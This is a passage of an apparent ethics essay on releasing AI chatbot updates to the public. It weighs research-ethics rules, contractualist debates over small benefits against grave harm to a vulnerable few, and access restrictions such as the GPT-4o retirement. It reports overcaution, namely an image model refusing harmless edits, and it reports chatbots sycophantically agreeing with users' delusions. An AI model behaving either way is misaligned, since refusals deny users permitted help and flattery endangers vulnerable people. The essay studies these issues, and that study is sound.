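*Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology* (Mollen, 2024) uses the Facebook study as a central example and argues that similar experiments should face similar rules whoever conducts them. Mollen considers four reasons for treating company research differently. The first, lower risk, fails because a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian in 2018, while plenty of university studies are harmless. Setting and purpose can't explain the difference either, since company and university researchers both work in the real world, and both may be trying to make money, solve a social problem or satisfy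 their curiosity.

The fourth reason is that university scientists have special duties because of their profession. Mollen is unsure about this. Scientists may owe the public more because the public pays for their work, but companies also rely on public roads and on the people who use their products. Mollen also objects to a system that places the heaviest duties on whichever profession is most willing to accept them.

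Unequal rules also create a loophole. If a university isn't allowed to collect certain data without consent, its partner company can collect the data and share it with the university. Mollen doesn't accuse the Cornell researchers of doing this on purpose, but thinks others could.

In the paper on language models, Mollen applies four principles that closely resemble the Belmont Report's: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy, and distributing benefits and risks fairly. Doing good requires a test to have some social value, but private companies may prefer profitable questions to ones that matter to the public. Respecting autonomy is difficult when an employer or a government office tests a chatbot that people can't easily avoid. Companies may also distribute risks unfairly by choosing to test in places with little oversight or on people who know little about the dangers.

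In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, data governance scholar Linnet Taylor criticizes generative AI as an extreme case of experimentation without any formal way to consider possible harms. Companies used to test software before releasing it, but many now keep it in "continual beta" and watch people use it. Taylor objects that much current regulation makes individuals responsible for AI safety, even though they are the subjects of the experiment. In *A Human Rights Framework for AI Research Worthy of Public Trust*, from the same magazine, Mary Gray accepts the Belmont Report as a starting point but thinks it focuses too much on individuals. An AI model can affect a whole community, including people who never contributed data to it.

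Millar and Heppner (2023) make the most practical proposal in *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public*. They want companies to adopt three practices from medicine when a technology poses significant risks to physical or mental health. The first is informed consent, which they say the usual license agreement doesn't provide. The second is the standard of care, under which researchers may not remove an effective protection to test a new one. The third is adverse event reporting, which would let the public see what harm a product does and could help a company decide when to stop a test.

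They illustrate the standard of care with the Uber crash. The car was a Volvo with a factory-installed emergency braking system, which Uber had turned off to test its own software. That software failed to recognize Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian when she crossed the road. An insurance industry researcher thought the Volvo system might have prevented her death. Consent forms for passengers or drivers would not have protected Herzberg, because she was a bystander.

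For a chatbot, the existing version's safeguards are a natural standard of care. A company would then need good evidence that a new version treats people in crisis at least as well as the old one before giving it to them. OpenAI's August 2026 update is a difficult case because its test results on self-harm conflicted. The reassuring online result is some evidence that the new model met the standard. But OpenAI could get that result only by giving the model to real users when the best evidence it had, from simulations, suggested that the model fell short. Millar and Heppner would have a reason to object to that step even if the update turned out to be harmless.

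### The objection that research is singled out

Companies change their products all the time without asking anyone. Facebook caused an outcry when it showed some users fewer positive posts for a week and measured the results. If it had made the same change permanently for everybody, it would have needed no ethics committee and might have attracted little attention. The pediatrician Richard Smithells pointed out the same inconsistency in medicine in the 1970s, when he complained that he needed permission to give a new drug to half his patients but not to give it to all of them.

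Journalists can interview people without an ethics board's approval, while scientists who ask the same questions need it. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls this kind of discrepancy the boundary problem of research ethics. If an activity is equally risky either way, it is hard to see why the wish to learn something should make it worse.

Michelle Meyer and colleagues found that many people seem to object to the learning itself. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019) covers 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director wants to prevent deadly infections by reminding doctors of safety steps. Each participant read about one of three plans: printing the steps on doctors' badges, hanging them on posters, or randomly assigning patients to doctors with one or the other to learn which worked better. People were more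 likely to consider the experiment inappropriate than either policy by itself. The pattern appeared in several other areas, including self-driving car design.

Other researchers dispute how general this aversion is. Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn found in *Critical Condition* (2020) that people disliked a corporate experiment no more than they disliked the worst policy in it. On their account, people who were angry at Facebook may simply have disliked a company making anyone's feed gloomier.

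Even so, Meyer's objection is strong, because rules that apply only to experiments could make people less safe. Suppose 10 million users each face a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious harm per year, and a new version doubles that risk. If the company gives the new version to everyone for a month, it will harm about 830 additional people. If it first tests the version on a random 1% of users for a month, it will harm about eight. A law that required months of review for the test and none for the full release would encourage the company to skip the test, even though the full release would harm more people and the company would learn less from it.

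A different criticism is that calling a new technology an experiment adds nothing. Since the 1980s, some philosophers and sociologists have described the introduction of any new technology as an experiment on society. Mollen notes that Martin Peterson considers this description essentially irrelevant, and that other critics think it makes the word "experiment" too broad to be useful. If a release is too dangerous, it is wrong because of the danger, whatever anyone calls it. Mollen avoids this criticism by discussing only actual tests in real conditions.

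These objections refute the idea that comparing two versions is wrong in itself, but they don't justify exposing people to a version that is worse for them. Meyer's participants judged policies that seemed acceptable for everyone affected, whereas a chatbot update may be fine for most users and dangerous for a few. If so, releasing it to everyone is worse than testing it, but both need a justification. Any duties should therefore depend on how much risk a company imposes and on whom, and should apply to full releases as well as A/B tests. That would largely answer Hansson's and Smithells's complaints about unequal treatment.

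Equal treatment could also mean weaker rules for universities. The legal scholar James Grimmelmann has argued that if companies don't need consent or oversight for experiments on social media, people should consider exempting academics too. Mollen favors stronger rules for companies but concedes there is little evidence about whether research ethics rules prevent abuse. The Zurich experiment suggests they may not always do so.

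Of the duties researchers owe their subjects, individual consent is the hardest to apply to AI releases. Mollen (2025), in *Prototype Ethics*, concludes that many real-world tests couldn't honor consent or the right to withdraw without drastic changes. A company can ask its users for consent, but it can't ask everyone who might receive an AI-written fraudulent email or step in front of a self-driving car. The duties to meet a standard of care and to report harm are much easier to apply, because a company can fulfill both without knowing exactly who is at risk.

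The Belmont commission also allowed researchers to withhold some information from participants if the study truly requires it, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and there is a plan to tell participants afterward when appropriate. Under this rule, a company could change the wording of a greeting without asking a billion people for consent. But it couldn't use a low average risk to show that the danger is minimal. A risk that seems like part of ordinary life when averaged over all users may be a hundred times higher for the most vulnerable 1%, who haven't been told about it.

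## Whether small benefits to many can outweigh grave harm to a few

An AI company could warn its users, report every injury, and still release an update that helps most people slightly but ruins the lives of a few. According to the third position, releasing the update is wrong however many people it helps, because small gains for some people don't justify grave harm to another.

Suppose a million people use a chatbot, and an update benefits each of them by 1 unit, perhaps by saving them some time. But 1,000 of them are prone to delusions, and the update also gives each of these people a 5% chance of a breakdown, which counts as a loss of 10,000 units. The gains add up to 1,000,000 units. About 50 people will have a breakdown, for a total loss of 500,000 units. The net gain is 500,000 units, or an average of 0.5 per user.

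Anyone who compares only total benefit and total harm, as the case for early release does, would approve the update. But each of the 1,000 has an expected net loss of 499 units (1 − 0.05 × 10,000), while everyone else gains 1 unit and risks nothing.

### Justifying a risk to each person

Under the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory, contractualism, an action is right only if it follows from principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People can object only on their own behalf, so a million people with trivial complaints cannot combine them into a large one, and the strongest individual complaint usually wins.

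Scanlon's best-known example concerns Jones, who has had an accident in a television transmitter room and is suffering extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free Jones only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks they should free him no matter how many millions are watching.

One reason not to add up benefits to different people is that nobody experiences the total. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, quotes C. S. Lewis on two people in a room who each have a toothache. Someone can say that the room contains twice as much pain, but neither person feels twice as much. Similarly, the update saves a million people a little time each, but nobody enjoys the combined benefit.

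If the company withholds the update, each user can complain about losing 1 unit. If it releases the update, a person who has a breakdown loses 10,000 units, but a person who is only at risk can expect to lose 499. Contractualists disagree about which of these two losses determines the strength of the complaint against releasing it.

### Judging by prospects or by outcomes

*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) defends the ex ante view, which judges a policy by each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Rüger describes Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralyzed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 children will probably die.

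Frick prefers the riskier vaccine, because anyone who cared only about one particular child would choose it. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralyzed leg 8 and death 0, the safe vaccine is worth 8 to each child and the risky one 9.99. The doctors could honestly tell the parents of a child who died that they had done what was best for that child. They couldn't say this if they chose a third vaccine, which also saves 999,000 children but is certain to fail 1,000 whose names the doctors already know. Frick would choose the safe vaccine over that one.

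The same reasoning gives two different answers about the chatbot update. If nobody can tell who is prone to delusions, every user has a 1 in 1,000 chance of belonging to the group, and therefore a 1 in 20,000 chance of a breakdown. That risk costs each user 0.5 units on average and the update gives them 1, so it seems to be in everyone's interest and Frick's view permits it. (A user might still reasonably refuse even a tiny risk of psychosis in exchange for a little time.)

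Now suppose the company learns that it can identify the 1,000 by how they use the chatbot at night. Each of them then has a complaint of 499 units against releasing the update, and nobody has a complaint of more than 1 unit against withholding it. On Frick's view, the company must now withhold the update, although it is no more dangerous than before.

This seems to reward a company for not finding out who is at risk. Frick partly answers this by arguing that doctors may use a vaccine without running a very expensive test to find the children it would fail, because there are "justifiable limits" on what they must spend on information. Presumably, doctors couldn't use this excuse if the test were cheap, and a company that already stores its users' ages and conversations couldn't use it either, at least where it could identify a group without much cost or intrusion.

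Rüger thinks the problem is more fundamental. In one example, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes and will shoot either at one weak box, killing the person inside, or at 25 strong ones, leaving those hostages permanently but slightly disfigured. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists would save Zeta. But if the boxes are opaque, each hostage's expected well-being is 9.62 out of 10 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Frick's view would then let somebody die to spare 25 people a fairly minor injury. Rüger considers this the kind of adding up that contractualism was meant to prevent.

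The chatbot update has the same feature. With 400,000 users and the same 1,000 at risk, each user's prospect would be −0.25 units, and on Frick's view the release would be impermissible even if nobody could identify the people at risk. If another 600,000 people who are in no danger signed up, each user's prospect would rise to +0.5 and the release would become permissible, even though the 50 people who have breakdowns would be no better off.

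The main alternative, the ex post view, is based on how the policy turns out for the people it harms. Scanlon held this view in 1998 but has since moved away from it. Otsuka argues in *Risking Life and Limb* for discounting a complaint by the chance that *someone* will suffer the harm, not by each particular person's chance. With 1,000 people each facing a 5% risk, it is practically certain that at least one will have a breakdown. That person's complaint therefore counts almost in full, at 9,999 units, and easily outweighs a complaint of 1. Under the ex post view, the update is impermissible whether or not anyone can identify the group.

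In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer (2021) recounts Otsuka's cases. In one, a government can stop a deadly pathogen in two ways. The first will make Bob Johnson of Florida lose a leg. The second will release dust over California that kills exactly one of its forty million residents, who has a genetic predisposition that nobody can trace. Each Californian's risk is tiny, but it seems clear that the government should save the Californian's life even though Johnson will lose his leg. Otsuka would say the same if a giant roulette wheel determined the victim by pure chance.

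Sophia Reibetanz defends a narrower version, in which the eventual victim's complaint counts in full only when somebody is certain to suffer harm. Steuwer objects that certainty shouldn't matter so much, since even a tiny chance that nobody is harmed removes it. If a coin toss will harm one of two people, the slight possibility that the coin lands on its edge shouldn't change the moral verdict. Similarly, there is a chance of roughly 1 in 20 sextillion that the update causes none of the 1,000 people a breakdown, and it would be absurd to approve the release for that reason.

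Discounting by the chance that someone will suffer harm also has a problem, because it can weaken a complaint even when the expected harm stays the same. Suppose the 5% is instead the chance that the whole update is faulty, in which case all 1,000 people will have breakdowns. The expected number of breakdowns is still 50, but there is now a 95% chance that nobody has one, so the worst-off person's complaint shrinks from nearly 10,000 units to about 500. In this example 500 still outweighs 1, but a weaker complaint might not. Steuwer argues that, on the ex post view, such cases cannot be treated alike without adding up different people's complaints. This matters for software, where one fault can affect every susceptible user at once.

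Steuwer proposes that a person whose danger is already settled can object to the whole of it, even if nobody knows who that person is. For example, a doctor might have to give two unconscious patients the same treatment, knowing that they have different diseases but not which patient has which. She knows that any treatment that suits one will be worse for the other, so she shouldn't treat their interests as the same just because each patient is equally likely to have either disease.

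Steuwer's proposal fits the chatbot case best. Altman's remark about a "small percentage" of vulnerable users shows that OpenAI knew such people existed, even if it couldn't identify them. If the 1,000 in the example are already prone to delusions, each has a complaint of 499 units regardless of what the company knows. The release would be easier to justify if the danger came from something that could still happen to anyone, such as a bereavement next year.

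### Exchanging risks fairly

In conventional risk analysis, an option passes if the total benefits across everyone exceed the total risks, whereas in clinical trials, each participant's benefits should outweigh their own risks. Hansson (2004), in *Weighing Risks and Benefits*, suggests that this difference comes from traditional habits of thought and social relations, and doubts that any consistent principle explains it. An AI release, with its double purpose, falls between the two.

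In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) starts from a right not to be put at risk by others and asks what could override it. Allowing only risks that benefit the person exposed would be too strict, because a stranger's driving endangers pedestrians without helping them. But people can exchange risks. Someone who accepts the danger from other people's cars may drive too, and someone who lives near a polluting factory may use products from another factory that pollutes a different town.

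Such an exchange can still be unfair. Hansson imagines a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. He therefore requires an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that benefits each person exposed.

The chatbot update fails this test by itself. It might pass as part of a larger arrangement if the 1,000 received more than 499 units each from other things the company does, such as a feature that helps them through a crisis. Even then, a surplus of 1 or 2 units would hardly be a fair share for the people who bear all the risk. It is also hard to decide how large the arrangement is, because a company that could count every benefit of modern technology could justify almost any release.

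### Adding with limits

Some philosophers think contractualists are right to protect the person with the most to lose but wrong to ban adding up different people's complaints altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example based on Derek Parfit's work, in which either one person suffers agony for a hundred years or a million people suffer it for a hundred years minus a day. The single person has a slightly stronger complaint than anyone else, but it would be very strange to let a million people suffer for that reason.

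Parfit suggests that people have stronger moral claims the worse off they are. Suppose one person, Blue, faces 100 days of pain and many others face 10 days each. Most people would treat Blue first, and Parfit thinks this is because Blue would be so much worse off than the others. If everyone faced 100 days, it would be better to spare each person 10 days than to spare Blue all 100.

Giving extra weight to the worse off can change whether the update is beneficial overall. If the losses of people who have breakdowns count double, the update's value falls to zero, and any greater weight makes it negative. But with enough users, the total gains exceed the losses at any fixed weight. If ten million people each gained 1 unit while the same 1,000 bore the risk, the losses would have to count twenty times, rather than twice, to cancel the gains.

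Many people believe they should save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden before saving one person from death, but should save that one person before sparing any number of people a very minor harm. In *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, Alex Voorhoeve (2014) explains both judgments by a principle called "Aggregate Relevant Claims", which says that weaker claims can add up only if each is strong enough to be relevant when compared with the strongest claim on the other side. Mann (2026), who defends this kind of view, gives the example that no number of mild headaches can outweigh a premature death.

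Voorhoeve decides which claims are relevant by asking whether an observer could sympathize with a person who wanted to put their own claim first. An observer can easily sympathize with someone who would rather keep the use of their legs than save a stranger's life, but much less easily with someone who would rather save a few minutes than spare a stranger a psychotic breakdown. On this view, the update's million small gains count for nothing against a loss of 10,000, so the company should not release it.

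But average benefit can mislead as much as average risk. Suppose 200 users gain 3,000 units each, perhaps because the update helps them discover a treatable disease, and everyone else gains about 0.4. The average gain is still about 1, but the 200 large gains add up to 600,000 units, against 500,000 units of expected loss. If a claim of 3,000 is relevant to a claim of 10,000, Voorhoeve's principle could permit the release. To use this defense, a company would have to show that the update does something important for some users, and high ratings from people who save a few minutes wouldn't show that.

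Limited adding doesn't settle whether to judge prospects or outcomes. If only prospects matter and nobody can identify the group, every user can expect to gain 0.5 units, so there is no conflict to resolve. Limited adding can also give inconsistent results. Part of Joe Horton's objection, which *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* responds to, is that two groups might each lose to another group but together beat those other two groups combined. For a software company, this could mean that two updates are each wrong to release separately but permissible as a bundle. Defenders of limited adding don't think the objection is fatal, but a company could exploit a rule with this flaw by choosing how to package its updates.

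### The case for adding anyway

Those who sum benefits across people reply that their critics' principles would forbid far too much. Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that many contractualist principles are aggregation under another name. She argues that the rest work only in unusual cases, and would rule out all action if people applied them to ordinary activities that carry some risk.

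Driving is a good test of the ex post view. Suppose a careful driver kills Bob, a pedestrian. Bob has benefited from cars all his life, but these benefits don't make up for an early death. If his complaint counts in full, it outweighs any driver's wish to get to work quickly, and the ex post view would seem to forbid driving. It would also require doctors to leave a million children with a paralyzed leg, even though the riskier vaccine offered each of them better prospects.

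The ex ante view can permit both driving and the riskier vaccine, because the risks are worth taking from each person's point of view. But James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, sees a dilemma for contractualists. If they judge outcomes, they can hardly justify most public policy, and if they judge only prospects, it is unclear how their advice differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

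The ex ante view can also forbid too much when some people share the risks but not the benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jeb, an Amish farmer who wants nothing from modern life but lives under a flight path. He gains nothing from air travel, yet falling debris could kill him. Contractualists can reply that Jeb does benefit from living in a society where everyone may pursue their own way of life, even if this imposes small risks on others. That reply is reasonable when the risk is tiny, but it would be a poor answer to someone facing a 5% chance of a breakdown.

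Giving grave harm absolute priority doesn't work well either. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, warns that theories with such priorities may become irrelevant to real decisions, absurdly demanding or paradoxical when applied to risks. Almost any change to a popular chatbot has some chance of contributing to a death. If no amount of convenience could justify even a one in a billion chance, its developer could hardly change anything.

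These arguments show that we can sometimes add up small benefits to many people, but they don't justify the update. Most people endangered by roads also use them, and the riskier vaccine improves each child's own prospects. The 1,000 chatbot users face a much larger risk than the other 999,000 and get no more in return, so a person can accept roads and vaccines and still reject the update.

The defense of summing is more convincing when both options risk grave harm. Hansson imagines a gas leak that a company can stop either by sending in a repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or by venting the gas, which would expose 10,000 neighbors to a 1 in 1,000 chance of death each. Hansson says a rational decision-maker may vent the gas to avoid treating the repairman unfairly. But about ten neighbors would then die, and it is hard to see why their deaths should matter so much less because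 nobody can predict which neighbors will die.

### Whether sparing later users can justify harm to earlier ones

Defenders of iterative deployment say that a release now will prevent worse harm later, so the comparison has grave harm on both sides. Suppose the update reveals a fault that would otherwise cause 200 breakdowns among a million later users. Preventing them would add 2,000,000 units, raising the update's total value from +500,000 to +2,500,000.

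In a similar case from Frick, Jones is now a miner trapped underground, and a rescue would use up money that could instead cut the risk of a fatal accident for 100 future miners from 3% to 1%. The safety work would save two lives on average, but Frick would still rescue Jones, because no future miner has as strong a claim as someone who is about to die. With 1,000 future miners, the safety work would save about twenty lives. Frick admits that the theory "goes too far" in this case and would also consider the total loss of life. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, likewise concludes that the ex ante view identifies important considerations but may not provide a complete ethics of risk.

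If nobody can predict which later users are in danger, the repair is worth only 2 units to each of them. Frick's view would therefore protect the 1,000 identified users, who each stand to lose 499, unless there were too many later victims to ignore. The ex post view treats the 200 later victims just like the 50 earlier ones. Each would lose about 10,000 units, and Scanlon allows numbers to break a tie between equally strong complaints. So although the ex post view forbade the update considered alone, it could permit it for the sake of later users.

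The probability that the lesson will work also matters. Rüger points out that there is only about a 60% chance that at least two of the 100 future miners would die, and thinks that a sensible ex post view should take this into account. A company would likewise have to consider the chance that the release reveals the fault and the repair still works on later systems. The earlier calculation assumed probabilities of 50% and 80% for these, which give only a 40% chance of both.

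There may also be a difference between accepting a risk in advance and refusing to help a particular person who is in danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites two cases from Frances Kamm. Many people would let ambulances speed if this saved five patients for every pedestrian it killed. But they would still let a driver brake for a particular pedestrian, even if the delay would kill five patients in the ambulance. By analogy, even if a company is allowed to release an update before it can tell who will be hurt, it shouldn't let a user's breakdown continue to learn more from it.

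The company could answer most of these objections if the 1,000 gained enough from the lesson themselves. Suppose all of them would also use the next version, and the repair would cut each person's chance of a breakdown in that version from 12% to 6%. The repair would be worth an average of 600 units to each of them, or 570 if it does nothing for the 5% who have already had a breakdown. The update leaves each of them 499 units worse off on average, so even with the lower figure they would gain 71 units each overall. Even the ex ante view would then permit the release, although the group is known.

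But this calculation assumes that the more dangerous version will be released anyway. If the same company would build it, the company could spare the 1,000 both risks by releasing neither version until it had found a safer way to learn, so it can hardly count protection from its own future product as a benefit to them. The argument is stronger if a competitor would release a similar system regardless and what the first company learned would make that system safer too.

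It also compensates the group only on average. The 50 people who have breakdowns may get nothing from the repair, and having had good prospects beforehand won't pay for their treatment. Endörfer (2025) argues in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* that the ex ante view cannot explain why such victims should receive compensation. Hansson's approach can explain this more easily, because on his view a good enough reason overrides a person's right not to be put at risk without cancelling that right. The company might therefore have been justified in releasing the update and still owe those 50 people a great deal.

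## The case against restricting access to protect a minority

In October 2025, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would loosen limits it had placed on ChatGPT out of concern for users' mental health. He wrote that the limits had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT will become friendly again* (2025). He said OpenAI could now safely relax most of the restrictions because it had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". In the same post, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025), he promised erotica for verified adults.

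The fourth position is that limits like these often move costs from one group to another without removing them. Its defenders argue that competent adults are entitled to choose their own risks, that restrictions burden many people who were never in danger, and that vulnerable people often have the most to gain from a chatbot because they have so little other help.

### The right to take one's own risks

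John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, not for the person's own good. We let people climb dangerous mountains and drink too much, so it seems odd to stop a widow from spending her evenings with a chatbot that talks like her late husband.

Altman takes a similar view. In a follow-up post quoted by Primetimer, he wrote that OpenAI is "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared its rules to film ratings. Joanne Jang, who led work on model behavior at OpenAI, had already applied the idea to image generation in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025), arguing that employees of AI labs shouldn't decide what other people may create. OpenAI also didn't want to decide which public figures were important enough to protect from unwanted pictures, so it created an opt-out list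 open to anyone its models could depict.

Mill's principle is less favorable to AI companies than it first appears. He thought it was fine to seize a man about to cross an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. Once the man knows the danger, he may decide for himself, unless he is a child, delirious, or too agitated to think clearly.

Chatbot users often don't know how risky a chatbot is. When OpenAI released its August 2026 update, its own tests gave conflicting results on whether the new model handled self-harm worse than the old one, and hardly any users could have taken this into account. Some users also can't judge the risk even if somebody explains it. A person who is becoming delusional may be the last to notice, and a chatbot that agrees with the delusion makes it harder to notice.

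Altman accepts much of this. His follow-up post made exceptions for minors, users with mental health problems and harm to other people. But autonomy requires that people make a choice, and a company that runs an A/B test chooses for them. Respect for autonomy is a good reason to let an informed adult switch on a riskier version, but not to give everyone that version by default.

### What limits cost everyone else

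Jang's essay is mostly about losses that are easy to overlook. She cites the phrase "invisible graveyards", which critics of drug regulators use for patients who die waiting for a useful drug. She finds the phrase too morbid for image generation, but thinks companies rarely consider the good things that never happen because they feared the worst case. She also thinks it is a mistake to require that small everyday pleasures be justified against hypothetical disasters.

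Some of the limits she describes were insulting as well as inconvenient. OpenAI's earlier image model refused to make a person in a picture heavier or their eyes more Asian. The refusals implied that being heavy or looking Asian was offensive, which demeaned some of the people the rule was presumably meant to protect.

There is also some evidence that most adults aren't in much danger. *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) used survey data from US adults to imitate a randomized trial. At follow-up, people who used generative AI at least several times a week scored 0.18 points lower on a 27-point depression scale than others did, a difference that was not statistically significant. But only 3,109 of the 19,099 participants returned for the follow-up, and the researchers say they can't rule out harm to vulnerable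 people.

A company could try to restrict only the people at risk, but it would often pick the wrong ones. Suppose 1,000 of a million users are prone to delusions, and a detector flags 90% of them and 1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 people who are at risk and 9,990 who aren't, so about eleven in every twelve people it flags would be restricted by mistake.

How much the false alarms matter depends on how the company responds to them. If the chatbot merely becomes less flattering and suggests a break, the 9,990 lose very little, and it would be strange to leave hundreds of people unprotected to spare them that. If the company closes their accounts or calls the police, the false alarms are a serious objection.

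So the argument about burdens is mainly an argument against crude limits. Jang wanted to replace blanket refusals with more precise rules. For example, OpenAI was working on ways to refuse harmful uses of swastikas while allowing educational ones, and chose stronger protections for people under 18. Someone who wants to limit the risk to vulnerable groups can agree with all of this.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

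Changing a model can sometimes burden users much more than a needless refusal does. GPT-4o, the model whose flattering update OpenAI withdrew in 2025, had a warm style that many people loved. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT that August, when it launched GPT-5, but restored it for paying users after they protested. Altman admitted that suddenly removing models people depended on had been a mistake, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT again on February 13, 2026.

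Over 21,000 people signed a petition to save GPT-4o, and one woman told the BBC she was in tears over the "death" of her AI husband, Barry, as Small (2026) reported in Entrepreneur. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of 1,482 social media posts from the protests, found signs of emotional attachment in 402 of them (27%). Other users had built their work around the model, and one complained that losing it without notice was "a huge blow to business". Many objected to having no say. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) also lists user rights among users' reasons for keeping the model, along with trust, emotional support and shared history.

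OpenAI (2026) explained the retirement by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that newer models now offered adjustable warmth. It didn't describe the retirement as a safety measure, but it was facing wrongful death lawsuits that named the model, and critics considered GPT-4o dangerously sycophantic. The replacement, GPT-5.2, was believed to set firmer boundaries, according to TechRadar's *I'm losing one of the most important people in my life*. Whatever OpenAI's motives, the retirement had the effects one would expect of a safety measure. It took away a model that may have endangered some users, and it hurt others who were attached to it.

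If 100 million people use ChatGPT on a given day, the 0.1% figure represents 100,000 people. Their loss of access barely affects average satisfaction, just as a few hundred breakdowns barely affect average risk. It would be inconsistent to count the harm a chatbot does to a small group but ignore the harm that removing it does to another.

The retirement also did not end the risk. Some users started building their own versions of GPT-4o (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). They could do this partly because OpenAI at first kept the model available to software developers (The Decoder, 2026, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*). These versions may lack whatever safeguards ChatGPT had added around the model.

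One reply is that the attachment was part of the problem. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If so, the petition is good evidence that people were attached to GPT-4o but weak evidence that the model was good for them. Their grief was still real, and OpenAI had sold them the product that caused it.

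OpenAI didn't have to keep GPT-4o forever, but it owed the users who were attached to the model some care in how it removed it. The second removal was better than the first because OpenAI announced it 15 days ahead, though that is still very little time for somebody who thinks of the model as a spouse.

### Whether vulnerable people have the most to gain

The argument for access begins with how little help many people get. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that only 23% of people with depression receive minimally adequate treatment even in high-income countries, and 8% in poorer countries. Many of the rest have no realistic alternative to a chatbot.

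*Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who had used Replika, an AI companion app, for more than a month. Ninety percent were lonely, and most earned less than $40,000 a year. Thirty students, or 3%, said without being asked that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. If even a few of those reports are accurate, banning such apps could lead to deaths.

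But the survey had no control group, so nobody knows what would have happened to the 30 without Replika. It also missed people who had quit within a month, perhaps after a bad experience, and anyone who had died. The survey is therefore a good reason to think a companion chatbot can help some desperate people, but it can't show whether such chatbots prevent more suicides than they contribute to. The results are also hard to generalize, because the data are from late 2021, when Replika combined a language model with scripts by clinical psychologists and referred users to crisis lines when they typed certain keywords. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a 2026 review, cites the 3% alongside another team's finding that none of 29 commercially available chatbots responded adequately to a crisis.

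Randomized trials give better evidence of benefit, but mostly for chatbots that specialists designed. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) tested Therabot, which a Dartmouth team had trained on expert-written therapy dialogues. The trial randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders to either Therabot for eight weeks, with daily reminders during the first four (106 people), or a waiting list (104 people).

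Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that after four weeks, scores on the 27-point depression scale had fallen by 6.13 points in the Therabot group and 2.63 points in the waiting-list group, a substantial difference of 3.5 points. Dartmouth's figure of a 51% average reduction in depression symptoms compares users with their own starting point, so it includes improvement that would have happened without the chatbot. Almost three quarters of the Therabot group were getting no other treatment, which supports the idea that a chatbot can help people who have nothing else.

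Therabot users also had human oversight that ChatGPT users normally lack. Staff reviewed every reply after Therabot sent it, according to The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports Heinz's conclusion that no generative AI was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health. The trial shows that a specialized, supervised chatbot can reduce symptoms, but not that a general chatbot can do so safely without supervision.

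*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* reports a larger trial, carried out in 2025 and published in 2026, that has a similar limitation. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues assigned 995 distressed Israeli students to an AI platform called Kai, group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. Kai reduced anxiety, measured on a 21-point scale, by about 2.2 points more than either alternative, and depression by about 2 points more than the waiting list. It had no detectable effect on post-traumatic stress.

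Dolan (2026), in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*, adds that group therapy did no better than the waiting list on anxiety, so it was not very hard to beat. Shoshani is also chief psychologist at the company behind Kai, and the students had only mild to moderate distress. Reichman University's *Therapy at your fingertips* notes that Kai has a human support team on call around the clock. Kai also seems to have made users less inclined to seek traditional therapy, which is worrying for anyone whose condition later gets worse.

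The trial by Kuta and colleagues is more relevant because one group used ordinary ChatGPT, running mostly on GPT-4o. They assigned 60 adults to have nine conversations with ChatGPT over three weeks, 44 to use a therapy chatbot, and 43 to do neither. Depression scores fell by 2.47 points more in the ChatGPT group than in the group without a chatbot, and the therapy chatbot did not do significantly better than ChatGPT.

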